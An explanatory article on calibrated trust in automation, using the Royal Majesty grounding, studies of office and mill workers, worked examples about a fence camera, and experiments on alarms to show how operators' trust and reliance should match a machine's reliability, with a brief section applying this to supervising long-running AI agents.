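# Calibrated trust in automation: matching operators' trust to a machine's actual reliability

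## What problem does calibrated trust address?

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a machine is at a given task under given conditions. It addresses two opposite mistakes, relying on machines that are failing and refusing help from machines that work. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and researchers have applied it to aircraft, ships, factories, cars, medical software and, more recently, AI systems.

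Lee and See's 2004 research review, *Trust in automation*, defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This includes autopilots and language models that write code. An operator is the person who uses or supervises such a machine and can accept, check or override what it does. Reliability is how often the machine does its task correctly under stated conditions. Those conditions matter, and a cruise ship ran aground when its automation was working outside them.

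### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it hit a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. These facts come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

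The ship's autopilot steered along a programmed track, using GPS positions to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. Investigators could not establish why, but the cable ran unprotected across a roof where crew members sometimes walked. The receiver then switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from the last known point, the compass heading and the speed, without accounting for sideways drift from wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates as if they were satellite fixes, and an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship steadily off its track.

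The receiver did signal the change, with a one-second chirp like a wristwatch's and the letters SOL and DR in small characters on a screen about three inches high. The screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The receiver could switch on a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. It also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. Raytheon, which built the receiver, assumed that any connected device would read that marking, but STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to do so.

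The one remaining safeguard was an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position. With the antenna disconnected, both positions were calculated by dead reckoning from the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound before the ship reached the shoal.

The crew did not notice for the rest of the voyage, which the NTSB puts at more than 34 hours. Lee and See give 24, but the accident report is the better authority. The master required the officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, and they did. But they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the electronic map. Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, was also on board and showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The second officer testified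 that he treated it as a backup in case GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems late that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with the ship's position, which must have been many miles off its track by then. Investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

The officers misread or ignored other evidence that the ship was off course. In the early evening the chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly, and he took it for the right buoy, but it was probably another one 15 miles from there. The second officer, on the next watch, never saw the following buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a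 yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead; he acknowledged the reports and did nothing. The officers normally set the depth alarm to sound at 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero. On the usual setting it might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The NTSB offered several explanations for why nobody checked, some of them tentative. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, so the officers may have thought they no longer needed to use two independent sources. The map display was detailed and convincing, and in the investigators' phrase the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". They had also come to depend on the loud alarm. In earlier spells of poor reception, which the crew called "chopping", the map had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded.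 On this voyage neither happened, and the officers probably took the silence to mean that all was well.

The officers' confidence therefore rested on a real record, and it was about right on average over those years. But the antenna had been connected throughout that time, so the record did not show how the system would behave with the cable off. A single overall level of trust could not help an officer see that this voyage was different.

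### Operators who refuse machines that work

Lee and See contrast the ship with the opposite failure, in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. They cite Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, a study of workplaces as computers were introduced. "Rejected" may oversimplify what happened in the mills. According to *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, operators who had once checked the pulp firsthand now had to monitor it through a computer. Some became dependent on a machine they did not trust, while others learned to rely on it completely.

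Zuboff's plainer examples of workers refusing to rely on a computer come from offices. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a bank that installed a system to do routine credit calculations for its analysts. Six months later, none of the twenty analysts had used it. A data analyst at a large bank redid most of the computer's calculations by hand, so a report took her almost twice as long as it should have. At a bank branch with a new on-line system, staff insisted on filling out the old paper tickets as well, and the operations manager asked, "How else can we be sure the system is correct?"

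The data analyst and the credit analysts had different reasons. The data analyst did not trust the system, with some reason, because her data sometimes came back mutilated or disappeared. The credit analysts mostly seem to have been protecting the part of the job they valued. One of them asked, "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?" That objection would apply even to a perfect calculator, so no evidence of accuracy would resolve it.

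### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance because of cases like these. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a machine or person will help achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it.

Earlier writers disagreed about what trust is. Some defined it as an expectation, some as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and some as the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See sorted out the confusion with a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator's experience with a machine shapes beliefs about it, those beliefs affect how much the operator trusts it, and that trust affects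 how inclined the operator is to use it. Whether the operator then uses it also depends on other things.

An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on, or may judge that setting it up would take more effort than it saves. Under a heavy workload, an operator may instead hand a task to a machine she doubts because otherwise nobody would do it. Lee and Moray studied how operators changed their control strategies when faults occurred in a system, and proposed that the choice between manual and automatic control depends on both trust in the automatic controllers and confidence in one's own ability to run the system by hand. On that model, two people with the same trust in a machine can behave in opposite ways, with a veteran who is confident in her own skill taking over and a novice leaving the controller running.

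So an observer cannot infer trust from behaviour. Usage records from the pulp mills would have made workers who depended on a machine they did not trust look like satisfied users. In the Royal Majesty case, the NTSB named the officers' "overreliance" as part of the probable cause, but that word describes their behaviour. The evidence about their attitude is their testimony, which suggested that they thought GPS superior to the other instruments on board. Over-trust (trust that exceeds what the machine can do) is therefore a good explanation, but not the only one. The probable cause also included poor training and poor design, and even a sceptical officer would have missed a badly placed screen.

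### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two failures their standard names. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead operators to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation.

Parasuraman and Riley wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse. Suppose a dangerous condition is present in one of every thousand checks, and an alarm always detects it but also sounds in one per cent of safe cases. Over a thousand checks, the operator hears one true alarm and about ten false ones. This seemingly excellent alarm is wrong about ten times out of eleven when it sounds, so the operator learns to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley blamed designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers without considering how rare the danger is.

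They used a third term, abuse, for what designers and managers do when they automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. Operators are then left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do, which encourages both misuse and disuse. Bainbridge (1983) had already observed that these tasks tend to be watching the automatic system and calling for help or taking control when it goes wrong. Taking control requires manual skill, and finding the fault requires an understanding of the process.

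All three terms apply to the Royal Majesty. The officers misused the map. They also came close to disusing the one indicator that was right, the letters SOL and DR. These had appeared in every spell of "chopping", most of which passed within minutes, and the NTSB thought the officers may have learned to pay them little attention. As for abuse, the cruise line had not bought the classroom and simulator training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The NTSB wrote to the company in its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) that the second officer had learned the system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and operating it under supervision in routine conditions, and so probably had very little experience of malfunctions.

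Misuse and disuse are behaviours, while over-trust and under-trust are attitudes. Lee and See say that over-trust may lead to misuse and distrust to disuse. The "may" is justified, given the example of the credit analysts.

### How the idea developed

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued from 1975 onwards that trust might govern people's relations with automation much as it governs their relations with each other. Lee and See cite two sources for calibration, the match between a person's trust and a machine's capabilities. These are Bonnie Muir's work of 1987 and a 1994 paper by John Lee and Neville Moray.

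By then Lee and Moray had modeled trust, using regression to identify what caused it to change and time-series analysis to describe how it changed over time. They also distinguished three kinds of information on which an operator can base trust: performance (what the automation does, including its track record), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The Royal Majesty's officers had years of performance information but much less about process. The danger lay in the process, because only someone who knew how the position alarm worked could have seen why its silence was no evidence that the position was correct.

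Lee and See then connected this work to research on trust between people. They added that trust can go wrong even when it isn't too high or too low overall, for instance when operators don't adjust their trust to a machine's different modes. More recently, Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, wrote that proper use of automation depends heavily on operator trust.

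### AI systems that work for hours unattended

An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, can now work for hours on a piece of software or a research question before anyone looks at the result. An operator who followed every step would lose most of the time saved. Lee and See observed that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation is impractical, and that it guides reliance when a machine is too complex to understand fully. Both conditions apply more strongly to AI agents than they did to the automation on a ship's bridge.

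A reviewer who reads only a coding agent's own summary, or runs only the tests the agent wrote, is checking the agent against itself, much as the Royal Majesty's crew plotted hourly fixes from the same GPS that was steering them wrong. An agent's good record on short, familiar tasks may be a poor guide to how it will handle a long task in unfamiliar code, just as the GPS's record with its antenna connected was a poor guide to its accuracy without it. The ship's receiver at least displayed "DR" when it lost its signal, whereas a language model often presents a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. An operator who has to step in after several hours must also work out what the agent has done, which is the problem Bainbridge described, with more to diagnose.

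STN Atlas had foreseen part of this. In its navigation manual for the ship's autopilot, the company warned that a navigator who oversees a faultless system may lose interest in overseeing it, and suggested automating the supervision as the next stage of development. Developers of AI agents do something similar when they set one model to monitor another, but somebody still has to decide how far to trust the monitor. An operator can also make the opposite error, redoing all of an agent's work by hand, as Zuboff's data analyst did with her calculations, and end up slower than before the machine was introduced.

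## What does calibrated trust mean, and how does it differ from general trust?

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well a machine does the job at hand, whereas general trust is a single level that does not vary with task or conditions. In the research, general trust can mean either a person's disposition to trust machines of any kind or the one overall rating they give a particular machine.

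### Disposition and overall rating

Much of the evidence about the disposition to trust comes from research on trust between people. Lee and See describe a questionnaire by the psychologist Julian Rotter, who thought of trust as an enduring personality trait. Its internal consistency was 0.76, meaning that a person's answers to different items agreed fairly well. When people took it again seven months later, their two scores correlated at 0.56, so the trait is measurable but changes a good deal.

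The Human-Computer Trust Scale is a comparable instrument for technology. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), respondents rate their agreement with a series of statements on a five-point scale, and the mean of their answers is the trust score. The paper warns against comparing scores across studies because the material researchers show respondents can affect their answers. If the mean is 3.8 in one study and 3.4 in another, the difference may come from the material rather than from how trusting the respondents are.

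According to Lee and See, a person's general disposition to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as a relationship goes on. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, list it as a source of miscalibration, since it can raise or lower someone's trust in a system regardless of what the system can do.

The evidence in Lee and See's review suggests that trusting people are, if anything, less likely than others to over-trust. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. People with a high propensity to trust others were also better at predicting who was trustworthy. Lee and See suggested that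 trusting people may adjust better to what a machine can do, but said that the idea needed more research. More research is needed because the automation result comes from one condition of one experiment, which counted the failures people caught and did not track their trust. Still, an employer can't tell from a disposition score whether someone will over-trust a particular machine.

The other sense of general trust is trust in a single machine as a whole. Some researchers treat general trust as a trait and specific trust as the product of a particular interaction, but Lee and See note that several studies suggest the two may differ only in level of detail. A rating of a whole autopilot would then be general compared with a rating of one of its modes. An overall rating can be accurate as an average, so it is easy to mistake for calibrated trust.

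### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Besides calibration, Lee and See use the terms resolution and specificity to describe how well trust matches a machine's capability. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part or aspect of the machine. Trust with high functional specificity differs between the machine's functions and modes. Trust with high temporal specificity reflects moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by a new situation, whereas trust with low temporal specificity reflects only long-term changes.

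Their diagram of calibration and resolution plots the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent over-trust, and points below it represent what they call distrust (under-trust). Resolution is poor where a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust, so that a person trusts a bad machine almost as much as an excellent one.

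Suppose a camera system at a warehouse fence labels each moving object as a person or not a person. It is right 98 per cent of the time by day and 70 per cent by night, and the guards use it as much by day as by night. Two guards, Martin and Ruth, each say how many labels in 100 they expect to be right.

| | Day | Night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's labels that are right | 98 | 70 | 84 |
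| Martin's rating | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Ruth's rating | 97 | 71 | 84 |

On the diagram, Martin's ratings form a horizontal line that crosses the diagonal. They are 14 points below it by day and 14 above it by night, while Ruth's are never more than a point off. Martin's errors cancel out in the average, so a manager who compared only each guard's average with the camera's average would find both guards perfectly calibrated.

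The difference matters when the guards decide which labels to check. Suppose the camera produces 500 labels by day and 500 by night, with 10 mistakes by day and 150 by night. Each guard has time to check 500 labels, and a check always reveals a mistake. Ruth checks all the night labels and lets 10 mistakes through. Martin has no reason to check one period more than the other, and if he spreads his checks evenly, he will let through about 80.

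Martin's trust lacks both resolution and specificity, but a guard can lack one without the other. A guard who rated the camera 86 by day and 82 by night would be adjusting her trust to the conditions, but with poor resolution, because her trust would fall only 4 points when reliability fell 28. Another guard might rate two cameras accurately overall, giving 97 to one that is right 98 per cent of the time and 71 to one that is right 70 per cent of the time, but give each the same rating day and night. His trust would have good resolution between machines but low temporal specificity. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a similar weakness, since their trust in GPS did not depend on whether its antenna was connected.

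In the camera example, Martin and Ruth give their ratings as success rates, which can be compared with the camera's record. Most trust questionnaires produce scores that can't be compared this way. A mean agreement of 3.8 out of 5, for example, doesn't correspond to any particular success rate, and Lee and See's axes have no numbers. With such a questionnaire, a researcher can check only whether people trust a machine more where it is more reliable.

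Wischnewski and colleagues set roughly that standard when they surveyed experiments on trust calibration. To qualify, a study had to measure trust, define or vary the system's ability, and match one against the other, for example by assuming that people should trust a highly reliable system more than an unreliable one. They left out studies that had only raised or lowered trust. If users trust a system more after reading an explanation, but nobody knows how good the system is, nobody can tell whether the extra trust is an improvement. Of more than 1,000 papers, 96 met this criterion and the others. The standard is still fairly loose, because a guard who rated the camera 60 by day and 40 by night would pass it as easily as Ruth does, while badly under-trusting the camera at both times.

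Ruth's good score depends on how finely one divides the conditions. Suppose the night figure of 70 per cent is really 90 per cent on dry nights and 50 per cent on wet ones, with equal numbers of each. Then her 71 is 19 points too low on dry nights and 21 too high on wet ones, so she is making Martin's mistake within the night condition. If every label were its own condition, perfectly specific trust would be 100 for each right label and 0 for each wrong one, and a guard who had it would not need the camera. Trust is therefore calibrated relative to some set of conditions. The useful conditions are those that change the machine's reliability and that the operator can recognise in time to act on them.

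### Trust that matches by luck

Trust can also match a machine's reliability for reasons that have nothing to do with the machine. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) exclude such cases from what they call warranted trust. They hold that people always trust a machine to do something in particular, such as give correct answers or avoid discriminating by race, and they call this a contract. A machine is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a person's trust is warranted if that trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the person's trust would change if somebody changed the machine's ability to keep the contract.

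Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, since a project with a large budget can pay for both. But if the interface is the reason for the trust, making the model's predictions worse would not reduce it. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and performs as the user expects. To find out whether a person's trust is warranted, they propose measuring it, then handicapping the model or replacing it with one that is always right, and measuring the trust again.

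A third guard, Ines, gives the same ratings as Ruth, 97 by day and 71 by night, but she doesn't base them on checking the camera's labels. She is uneasy after dark and trusts everything less then. At this point she is as well calibrated as Ruth. Then the supplier fits an infrared lens that makes the camera right 98 per cent of the time at night as well. Ruth, who checks labels, notices fewer mistakes and raises her night rating. Ines keeps hers at 71 and continues to check labels that no longer need it.

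Trust can also be warranted but poorly calibrated. A guard might rate the camera 85 at night, when it is right 70 per cent of the time, and 95 if the supplier improved it to 80 per cent. The camera's ability causes his trust, so the trust is warranted, but it is 15 points too high. Much of the literature still treats warranted and calibrated trust as the same thing. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) write that trust is appropriate, calibrated or warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, but elsewhere they define trust calibration as the correspondence between perceived and actual trustworthiness. Ines's trust meets only the second definition.

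The causal test also doesn't specify which changes in the machine should count. The Royal Majesty's officers went on trusting GPS after a loose antenna cable made the receiver lose its satellite fixes, which amounted to an accidental version of the experiment that Jacovi and colleagues propose. Read literally, the definition still makes their trust warranted, because it came from years of good service and a receiver that failed with a loud alarm would surely have shaken it. An operator's trust has to respond to the failures that are likely to happen, including quiet ones, and not just to some conceivable failure.

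A person can have warranted trust in a machine she has never used. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when a person understands how a model reaches its decisions and finds that the process matches her idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, which she may know from its record in use, from tests or from an expert's opinion. It depends on the quality of that evaluation, and in particular the test cases have to resemble the cases the machine will handle. Test results could give a guard who had never worked a night shift warranted trust in the camera, if the tests took place at a fence like hers.

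### Machines that are predictably wrong

An average can also make a machine look worse than it is. Jacovi and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, which is no better than chance. Then an explanation shows a pattern in its errors. A credit-scoring model, for instance, might be right more often about some groups of applicants than about others. The user can now tell when to expect a correct answer, even though the model's accuracy has not changed. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones, rather than on its overall performance.

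The user can do even better if the patterns are strong enough. Suppose the model is right about 90 per cent of one half of its cases and 10 per cent of the other half, so its overall accuracy is 50 per cent. A user who knows this can accept its answers in the first half, reverse them in the second, and be right 90 per cent of the time.

The extreme case is a machine that is almost always wrong. Suppose an installer swaps the fence camera's two labels, so that 98 per cent of its daytime labels are wrong. A guard who knows about the swap reverses every daytime label and is right 98 per cent of the time, as often as before. Her trust in the daytime labels is calibrated if it is about 2 in 100, yet she depends on the camera completely. The idea of a contract explains how both can be true. She has good warrant to distrust the camera to give the correct label, and she trusts it to give the opposite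 one.

This trick works because there are only two labels. If the camera chose among ten kinds of object, knowing that a label was wrong would rule out one kind and leave nine. Operators can also correct for a constant error, such as a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. Both corrections work only while the fault stays the same. If a technician repairs the camera without telling the guard, she will be wrong 98 times in 100 by day.

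### Confidence calibration is a property of the machine

Computer scientists use "calibrated" to describe a system's probabilities, not an operator's trust. Many AI systems attach a probability to each answer, and confidence calibration means that these probabilities match how often the system is right. *U-Trustworthy Models* (2024) defines this formally for yes-or-no questions. Of all the cases to which a calibrated model assigns a 70 per cent probability of "yes", 70 per cent turn out to be "yes", and the same holds for every other probability.

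The shared vocabulary causes confusion. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes a method for adjusting the output of systems that detect manipulated video, so that 90 per cent of the frames that score 0.9 should be fakes. This is confidence calibration, despite the word "trust" in the title. The score doesn't measure how far to trust the detector, since 0.1 indicates that a frame is real about as firmly as 0.9 indicates that it is fake.

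A machine's confidence can be calibrated when a person's trust in it is not, and vice versa. If the fence camera displays "99% sure" beside every label, that figure is badly wrong, especially at night, but Ruth has learned to ignore it, so her trust is as well calibrated as before. If the camera instead displays an accurate 98% by day and 70% by night, but Martin never looks, he will still trust it at 84% day and night.

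If the camera displayed "84% sure" beside every label, its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, because labels marked 84 per cent would be right 84 per cent of the time. A guard who fully believed the display would still be in the same position as Martin. A calibrated confidence figure can therefore have the same defect as an overall rating, and it helps an operator only if it also distinguishes labels that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. *U-Trustworthy Models* argues that a calibrated classifier can be incompetent, while a miscalibrated one that ranks cases in the right order can still be trustworthy, since a user with a sensible cut-off point can make good decisions from the ranking alone. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* accordingly measures competence separately from calibration, by how well a detector's scores separate fakes from genuine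 frames.

### How US defence bodies use the term

In 2023 Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the US Department of Defense launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. The university's announcement, *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* (2024), says the Center was created because no established standards exist for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems, but it does not define the term. It comes closest in a remark by Kimberly Sablon, the department's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, that people have to understand a system's capabilities and limitations to use it responsibly. Her remark is about the operator, but most of the Center's stated aims are about the machine, which should be safe, reliable and trustworthy before anyone uses it in a critical situation. Developers could meet those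 aims without finding out what operators believe about the machine.

In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), Army researchers in the Center's programme, collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top war game to live firing with an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot. They judged existing trust questionnaires too general for weapons in battle, so their own items compared the AI with a "battle buddy" on things like covering fire and the risk of shooting one's own side. In effect, they were trying to measure trust with more functional specificity.

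The first version of the questionnaire did not work well. The researchers analysed which answers went together and found four groups of items, one of which made little sense because positive statements about trust counted negatively in it. They concluded that the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust, and thought that confusing or double-barrelled questions might be partly to blame. Specific questions are also not enough for calibration, because somebody has to establish what the weapon can do. The live firing came closest to this. Soldiers used the drone in three groups, each with a different level of successful performance, until all three drones broke. The paper describes the method but gives no trust scores, so it does not show whether the soldiers' trust followed the drones' performance.

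The Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), another Department of Defense body, defines calibrated trust as the alignment of one party's willingness to trust with the other party's trustworthiness, and vice versa. The "vice versa" makes trust mutual, which suits two organisations better than a guard and a camera. The definition also differs from Lee and See's because willingness is an intention, whereas they treat trust as an attitude that comes before any intention.

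In *Trust Us* (2024), Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen of Sandia National Laboratories show why that difference matters. A driver's usual route to work will most likely get her there slightly early, but her outdated navigation system suggests local roads, which may get her there early or late. She can judge the system quite accurately and still be wrong to follow it, because she has too little confidence in her own sense of the traffic or because of how she weighs the risks. They therefore call trust appropriate when a person decides to use the machine in the cases where she should and decides against it in the cases where she shouldn't. Ruth's accurate 71 is not enough to decide whether she should act on the camera's labels at night, because that also depends partly on how well she can see the fence herself.

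## How much should an operator rely on an imperfect machine?

Ruth, the warehouse guard, has to accept the next label, check it or go by her own eyes; she can't act on 71 per cent of it. The best choice depends on how well she can see, how burdensome a check is and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Following an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time

Suppose an aid is right 80 per cent of the time, the operator alone is right 60 per cent of the time, and nothing shows which cases the aid gets wrong. If the operator always follows the aid, she will be right 80 per cent of the time. If she instead matches her reliance to the aid's accuracy, following it on a random 80 per cent of cases, she will be right 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76 per cent of the time. In general, if she follows the aid on a random share r of cases, she will be right 60 + 20r per cent of the time, which is highest when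 r is 1.

An operator who is right 85 per cent of the time alone should never follow an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time, whereas an operator who is right less often than the aid should always follow it. Calibrated trust in the aid is 80 per cent for both, so the same level of trust can justify always or never following a machine, depending on the operator's own accuracy.

Following the aid some of the time helps only if the operator has some way to tell when to override it. If the first operator's mistakes are independent of the aid's, she is right on 60 per cent of the 20 cases in 100 that the aid gets wrong, or 12 cases. If she could identify those 12 and override the aid only on them, she would score 92, the most she could achieve this way, compared with 80 for the aid alone. Overriding it at random would lower her score below 80.

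### When is a check worth its cost?

Operators can often check an output before they act on it. Let p be the chance that the output is right, L the loss from an uncaught error and C the cost of a check. Suppose for now that a check catches every error. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. With one, the operator pays C and loses nothing more. She should therefore check when

(1 − p)L > C,

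or equivalently when p is below 1 − C/L.

If a check costs 10 and an uncaught error costs 1,000, checking is worthwhile only when the machine's reliability, p, is below 0.99. A machine that is right 98 per cent of the time makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. Those errors cost 20,000 if nobody catches them, while checking every output costs 10,000. At 99.5 per cent, uncaught errors cost 5,000 and the checks still cost 10,000. An operator should therefore check every output from the first machine and none from the second, although her trust in the two should differ by only 1.5 percentage points.

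An error in trust matters when it puts the operator on the wrong side of the threshold for checking, so a small error near the threshold can matter more than a large one far from it. Ruth estimates that the fence camera is right 97 per cent of the time by day and 71 per cent by night, close to the real 98 and 70, while Martin estimates 84 per cent at all hours. If a check costs 10 and a mistake costs 1,000, checking is worthwhile whenever the camera is less than 99 per cent reliable. Both guards' estimates are always below that, so both check everything and Ruth's better calibration gains nothing.

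Martin's misjudgement can make him check too much or too little, depending on how much a mistake costs. If a mistake costs only 200, the threshold falls to 95 per cent. Ruth stops checking by day, while Martin goes on checking everything. Over 500 daytime and 500 night-time labels, his checks cost 10,000, while her checks and the 10 mistakes she lets through cost 7,000. If a mistake costs 50, the threshold is 80 per cent, and Martin stops checking altogether. He lets through 160 mistakes, which cost 8,000. Ruth still checks at night, and her checks and mistakes cost 5,500.

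Real checks miss some errors, and one that catches only a share d of them is worth making when d(1 − p)L > C. If d is one half and the costs are unchanged, checking stops being worthwhile when the machine is right 98 per cent of the time rather than 99, so a less effective check is worth making in fewer cases. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, such a check costs 10 and cuts the expected loss per output from 100 to 50. The remaining loss may be large enough that the operator does better to leave the machine off.

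A check can also go wrong in the other direction, when the operator rejects an output that was right. If that happens to a share f of right outputs and costs K each time, the condition becomes

d(1 − p)L > C + fpK.

Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct outputs, and a wrong rejection is as bad as an uncaught error. The threshold is then about 96.7 per cent.

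The value of d depends on whether the check is independent of the machine. The Royal Majesty's hourly plots used coordinates from the GPS, so d was zero, and the plots were not worth the trouble as a check on the GPS, however large L was.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most times it sounds

In all these calculations, p is the chance that the particular output is right. For an alarm, p can be far from the machine's overall reliability. Suppose 1 case in 100 is a threat, and a detector sounds for 95 per cent of threats and 5 per cent of harmless cases. Among 10,000 cases, it sounds for 95 of the 100 threats and 495 of the 9,900 harmless cases. An alarm is therefore right 95 times in 590, or about 16 per cent of the time. The detector stays silent in the other 9,410 cases, of which only 5 are threats, so silence is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

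The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If b is the base rate (the share of cases that are threats), h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, then the chance that an alarm is right is

hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

Parasuraman and Riley's warning about rare dangers rests on the same arithmetic. If half of all cases were threats, this detector's alarms would be right 95 per cent of the time. A supplier who tests a detector on equal numbers of threats and harmless cases will report a figure that is accurate for the test but badly wrong for a fence where threats are rare. The frequency of threats is one of a detector's operating conditions, along with light and weather.

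An operator who rightly has little trust in any one alarm, because most are false, may still need to respond to all of them. If a response costs 10 and a missed threat costs 1,000, a guard should respond whenever the chance of a threat exceeds 1 per cent. The chance is 16 per cent after an alarm and about 0.05 per cent after silence, so she should respond to every alarm. Without the detector, the total cost would be 100,000 whether she investigated all 10,000 cases or investigated none and missed 100 threats. With it, she responds to 590 alarms and misses 5 threats, at a total cost of 10,900.

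### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Because alarms and silence can differ so much in reliability, the psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on an alarm, and reliance is refraining from action while there is none. "Reliance" usually has a broader meaning, so this section uses "reliance on silence" for Meyer's term. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, explains that compliance should ideally depend only on how often alarms are right, and reliance on silence only on how often silence is right. False alarms should then make operators slower to respond to alarms, and misses should make them watch the raw data more closely, but neither should have the other's effect.

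Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this with pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots steered between waypoints, searched for targets and watched four gauges, with an imperfect alarm to warn them of gauge faults. According to the summary of the results in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), misses affected only pilots' reliance on the alarm's silence. False alarms seemed to affect both that reliance and pilots' responses to alarms, though the evidence that they affected both was statistically weak. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues then tracked pilots' eyes for *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* and found that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

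Dixon and colleagues designed their 2006 experiment to settle the question. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each student completed 80 half-minute trials, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. Some students had no aid to detect these faults, some had a perfect one, and two other groups had aids that were right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60 per cent. One aid caught all 40 faults but gave false alarms in 32 of the other trials. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

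The two imperfect aids were equally reliable overall but called for opposite behaviour. The aid prone to false alarms was right in 40 of the 72 trials when it sounded and in all 8 when it stayed silent. The aid prone to misses was right in all 8 trials when it sounded and in 40 of the 72 when it stayed silent. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect, so a student with the first aid could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, and a student with the second could have responded to every alarm without checking the gauge.

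Students with the miss-prone aid behaved much as they should have. They responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41), and went along with its silence in only 5 per cent of the trials in which it missed a fault. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine alarm. They also steered worse before any alarm had sounded, with an average tracking error of 243, against 131 or less for students with a perfect aid or none. They were worse at detecting faults than students with no aid.

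The poor steering suggests that false alarms also made students rely less on the alarm's silence, even though silence was never wrong. But the students might instead have watched the gauge early to be ready to judge the alarm, which sounded in nine trials out of ten and was wrong almost half the time. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation and noted that these students took longer to decide than the others did. That shows the early looks did not help much, but it does not show that distrust of silence caused them.

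Wiczorek and colleagues tested aids that produced both false alarms and misses. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, each shown for two seconds. Half the grids contained a 3. Before each grid, a red cue meant the aid had found a 3, and a green cue meant it had not. When red cues were right 90 per cent of the time, students complied with them about equally whether green cues were right 75 or 95 per cent of the time. But when red cues were right only 75 per cent of the time, students ignored the green cues, even though these were right 90 per cent of the time.

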